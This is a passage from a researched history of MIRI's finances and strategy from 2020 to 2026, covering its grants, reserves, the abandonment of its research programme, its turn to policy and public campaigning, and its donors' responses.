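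The $7.7 million grant of February 2020, together with what remained of the 2019 grant, covered about 60 percent of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, according to MIRI (2020). Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, was originally to provide $1.46 million of this money, but Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with him and other funders took his place. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had before. It gave no new evidence that the unpublished research was going well, yet its yearly support had more than tripled since 2018.

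These grants are evidence against the donor-pressure account. Open Philanthropy gave them for general support, which left the choice of research to MIRI. The exception was $150,000 in 2018 for a programme that paid technically skilled people to retrain for alignment work. MIRI knew by early 2020 that nondisclosure was discouraging some of its smaller donors, but it kept the policy. Doing so might have been harder if Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, had also insisted on published results.

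### The end of the programme

In its review of 2018, MIRI described its research progress as steady and significant but much slower than it would have liked. Soares wrote in December 2019 that he was disappointed by how long he had spent clearing up his own confusions, but that he expected exciting results on central alignment problems reasonably soon. MIRI was raising money at the time, so it had a reason to sound hopeful. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in February 2020.

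In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, Soares wrote that the unpublished research programme had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky had lost hope in it partly because the research was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. He did not know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the subject was too difficult, or the theory behind it was wrong. Outside researchers could not do much to help answer that question because MIRI had published so little of the work. Some staff left, some looked for new approaches, and others tried to rescue parts of the old one.

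His reasons did not include a shortage of money. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. Its spending peaked that year, partly because it had moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. It held no winter fundraiser, preferring to wait until it had firmer plans to show donors.

MIRI did not yet know what would replace the programme, but it could afford to wait. About half of the money from Open Philanthropy's latest grants was still to come, and MIRI was free to spend it on something else. It expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021.

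## Large reserves and the turn to policy and public communication, 2021–2026

### The gifts of May 2021

In May 2021, five months after giving up on its main research programme, MIRI announced the two largest cryptocurrency gifts it had ever received. The larger was 3,001 MKR, tokens whose holders vote on how to run MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a digital currency meant to keep a stable value. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. They came from the anonymous investor who had also given in 2017, and MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the gift a year until 2025. The other gift, 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159, came unexpectedly from Buterin, and MIRI mentioned no time limit on it.

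The yearly limit had little effect on MIRI at first because its work was shrinking. MIRI spent about $5.4 million in 2022. One year's $2.5 million covered about 46 percent of that, and Buterin's ether could have paid the rest for a year and a half. From 2021 to 2024, the time-restricted gift supplied $10 million, or 39 percent of MIRI's spending.

The limit also held back $5.6 million until 2025, when MIRI again had a programme it wanted to expand. That sum equals 73 percent of MIRI's spending that year. MIRI had described both gifts as contributions to its research programme, but by 2025 it was free to spend what remained on campaigning for a halt to AI development. The investor may have been happy with that, but nobody could have given money for that strategy in 2021, because MIRI had not yet thought of it.

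### Two years without a main programme

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, as Bourgon explained in its January 2024 strategy update (MIRI, 2024). It kept its agent foundations team the same size and gave some support to what was left of the 2017 research programme. Its staff debated other alignment researchers and wrote up their own views at length. They also helped set up a shared office for Redwood Research and similar alignment organizations.

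MIRI did not need a fundraiser for any of this. It later attributed this to the large donations of 2020 and 2021 and to its own reduced research ambitions. When it considered a fundraiser in 2024, its reserves had lasted longer than expected, because it had forecast higher spending and because it kept most of the money in US and foreign stocks and bonds, which did well that year. MIRI now expected to have $16 million at the end of 2024. The investment gains therefore helped it put off asking donors to support a strategy it had adopted since its last fundraiser.

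MIRI's large reserves gave it security, but they also let it go six years without a full test of what its supporters thought of its plans. An organization that asks for money every year finds this out soon. MIRI also had little to show its supporters at first. In a comment under its 2024 funding update, one reader found it odd that a year-end review said so little about what MIRI had done that year. A member of the communications team replied that much of the year had gone into hiring and preparation, and that donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal.

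### Why MIRI turned to policy in 2023

MIRI lost hope in alignment research well before it turned to policy. In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". In essays from this period, MIRI argued that people knew far too little to align systems smarter than themselves and that most researchers in the field were avoiding the hardest problems. But MIRI thought a worldwide halt to AI development was even less likely than a technical solution, so it had no reason yet to switch to policy.

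In 2023 MIRI changed its mind about the second point. Yudkowsky was interviewed on the podcast *Bankless* in February, and in March he published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AI models. The article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and according to Stewart, who wrote MIRI's April 2024 newsletter, it led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. People with no technical background reacted more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Then Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, spoke publicly about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

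Meanwhile, OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. They now found it more plausible that someone could build a dangerous AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In a poll of most MIRI researchers that autumn, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

An interview and an article cost much less than a research programme, so MIRI had been able to test public communication before committing to it. The test was limited because MIRI judged the reaction itself, and page views are weak evidence of what governments will agree to. MIRI wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of looked worse.

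MIRI's main aim was an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field if they later decided they had to. MIRI's researchers could do useful work on this even while politicians remained unconvinced.

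MIRI did not cite donors' wishes or a shortage of money among its reasons. The views-first account fits this change well, although the reserves explain why MIRI could make it without first consulting its donors. It is less clear exactly when MIRI made the change. In a *Written statement* for a US Senate forum on AI, dated November 29, 2023, Bourgon (2023) still told senators that MIRI studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. About five weeks later, MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably rank above research.

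### Disagreement over giving up research

MIRI's announcement included a dissent from Lisa Thiergart, who managed its research. She agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought that over a longer period MIRI's main strength was research, and that it should hire more people for experimental work. She wanted technical arguments that would persuade government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, and expected more from these than from philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also doubted that regulation would achieve much within one to three years.

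MIRI soon began some of the work she had asked for, though it did not adopt her order of priorities. By April 2024 she and Peter Barnett had formed a technical governance team, which MIRI hoped to expand to between five and eight people by the end of the year. The team planned to examine AI companies' safety policies, work on alternative safety standards and answer requests for comment from bodies such as the European Union and the United Nations.

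Readers of the update on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts, raised a more basic objection. One commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the alignment problem, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure proved little. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, before Einstein showed they did not need it. On this view, a field can look hopeless until shortly before somebody finds the right concepts, and it needs more independent thinkers.

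The main questions are how much time remains and who would do the thinking. Someone who expects AGI within a decade can accept everything in the ether example and still want governments to delay it. Soares and Yudkowsky went further. They believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smart enough to solve the problem.

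Agent foundations had poor prospects at MIRI because its two most prominent researchers held that view. In its January 2024 update, MIRI still promised to continue alignment research and expand the research team. By December 2025 it described itself as having a communications team and a governance team, and mentioned only "a small amount" of alignment research. On its history page, MIRI dates its work on foundational mathematics to 2013–2018.

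### What a charity may do in politics

MIRI's legal status limits how it can pursue the new strategy. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so its American donors can deduct their gifts. In return, it may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. Lobbying here means trying to influence particular legislation, either by giving legislators a view on it or by urging the public to contact them. Publishing a general argument that superintelligence is dangerous does not count as lobbying.

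"Substantial" is vague, so the law lets charities choose to be held to a spending limit instead. For a charity with a budget of $8 million, the limit would be about $550,000 a year, and no more than a quarter of that could be spent urging the public to lobby. Organizations under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without such a limit, but their donors generally can't deduct their gifts.

Bourgon wrote in the update that this status somewhat limited MIRI's policy work and that MIRI worked closely with organizations freer to engage in advocacy. MIRI's communications manager later told a reader that it was unlikely to build a policy division and instead gave technical advice to allied groups. The reader replied that MIRI could fairly easily set up a sister organization under section 501(c)(4). Tax-deductible money thus comes with a condition, set by Congress and not by donors, that favours books, briefings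 and draft treaties over campaigns for particular bills.

### Whether the donors followed

MIRI did not know whether the donors who had paid for mathematics and engineering would also pay for publicity. In 2024 it thought fundraising might become easier, because AI risk was getting more attention and the new message was much simpler than the old research. But fundraising might equally become harder, in which case MIRI would have to change its plans drastically.

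MIRI finally asked for donations in December 2025. MIRI (2025) expected to end the year with $10 million and spend about $8 million in 2026, so it needed another $6 million to have two years of reserves. It hoped to raise $4.4 million of this from donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer has been Jaan Tallinn, would match the first $1.6 million they gave.

A reader of MIRI's appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of MIRI's recent projects and what each had cost, and suspected that nobody could find one because of MIRI's old policy of secrecy. A MIRI employee answered that secrecy had little to do with it. The employee said that MIRI wanted to be free to try many unusual things, most of which would fail, without justifying each one in advance, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific, measurable result should give it less. The reader replied that other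 flexible organizations still explain which projects worked and how they can tell. When asked for examples, the employee counted agent foundations and the book that MIRI's leaders had just published as clear successes. The employee thought the large research push had been the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing.

Another critic argued that MIRI's claims needed close scrutiny because it was asking for money that could otherwise help the world's poorest people, farm animals or other AI safety groups. The critic said that MIRI's argument had hardly changed since before deep learning, the method behind today's AI, and that Yudkowsky had never shown that it applied to the new systems. The employee replied that the argument had never depended on a particular kind of AI, and that any system able to do what people most want from it would be very hard to make safe. Deep learning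 made matters worse, the employee said, because nobody understands what training produces.

This exchange resembles the complaints about nondisclosure in 2019. MIRI now worked in public, but donors still found it hard to compare MIRI with other charities.

In its review of the fundraiser, MIRI reported $1,802,437 from donors, 41 percent of what it had hoped they would give. Donors gave 71 percent of that on or after December 25. The full match brought the total to $3,402,437, and MIRI called the fundraiser its largest ever. Without the match, it raised less than the 2017 fundraiser, when about the same number of people gave $2.5 million at the height of a cryptocurrency boom. This time cryptocurrency prices were falling, and MIRI thought this might have reduced donations.

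About 155 of the roughly 350 donors had given before, and they provided 62 percent of the donated money, or about $7,200 each on average. The 195 new donors gave about $3,500 each. So many old supporters accepted the new strategy, and it also attracted new ones. The figures cannot show how many former donors decided against it, since people also stop giving for unrelated reasons.

In January 2026 an anonymous donor contacted MIRI and offered $2.9 million to cover the rest of the $6 million goal. Shortly after, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together they gave seven times as much as the fundraiser's 350 donors, which left MIRI much less dependent on the people who had asked for project lists and costs. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, but no longer had to.

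Moskovitz's money had already supported MIRI's research through Open Philanthropy, and this gift was larger than any Open Philanthropy grant to MIRI. MIRI did not give Moskovitz's reasons or mention any conditions in its announcement, so it is unclear whether he meant the gift as approval of the turn to policy. The gift came about three years after MIRI began to change course. MIRI had been planning to raise the money elsewhere, so it evidently had not been counting on this gift.

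### What the money has paid for

MIRI's largest project of 2025 was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that came out in September and reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI paid to produce and promote the book, which it regarded as a warning to the public, not a source of funds, and reported that these costs far exceeded any income from it. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, though MIRI acknowledged that this might not lead them to act. MIRI's total spending in 2025 was almost the same as in 2020, when the engineering programme was at its peak.

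The governance team cost less and produced more technical work. It studied whether governments could monitor the computing power that companies use to train advanced AI, and drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. It also contributed to the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. In late 2025, Bourgon testified before a Canadian House of Commons committee.

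MIRI made its 2026 budget before the two large gifts arrived. The table shows its median projection in millions of dollars, with small differences due to rounding.

| Area | Staff | Other costs | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operations | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Outreach | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Research | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

Most of the budget's "research" spending is for the governance team's work, which leaves little for the alignment research that was once MIRI's main expense. The projection included $600,000 to $1 million for new staff. MIRI said its total spending could exceed $10 million.

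In the same appeal, MIRI said it expected to produce less new material in 2026 and to help others use its existing material. It also planned to respond more to the news and try a range of experiments. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced one of these experiments in June, a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch. In September, MIRI gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book.

In November, MIRI launched its most conspicuous experiment, an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to online without reading. The terms that visitors have supposedly accepted include that AI systems are escaping control and that this "will very likely kill everyone". Visitors can sign a message telling AI companies that they do not accept these terms. This kind of appeal probably falls outside the legal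 definition of lobbying because it addresses companies and names no bill.

This kind of campaigning follows from MIRI's (2024) view, set out in its communications strategy, that elected politicians want to please voters, so regulation becomes more likely as more voters demand it. It is unclear whether the advertisement will persuade many voters. On LessWrong, rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, reported plans to show the film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York, but doubted that it would convince anyone new to the subject. rcc objected that the film never defines superintelligence and that it makes viewers feel that extinction would be bad, which they already believe, without explaining why AI would cause it. Caleb Biddulph replied that films such as *The Terminator* had already made the idea familiar and that many people respond better when the emotion comes first and the arguments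 later. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, since people take silence as a sign that few care.

MIRI has not published the campaign's cost on its website. A large reserve makes this sort of project easier to attempt, because nobody can tell beforehand whether it will work. MIRI's newest posts in early December 2026 were about rogue AI agents, China's willingness to negotiate and the growing public debate over a slowdown, and none announced a winter fundraiser.
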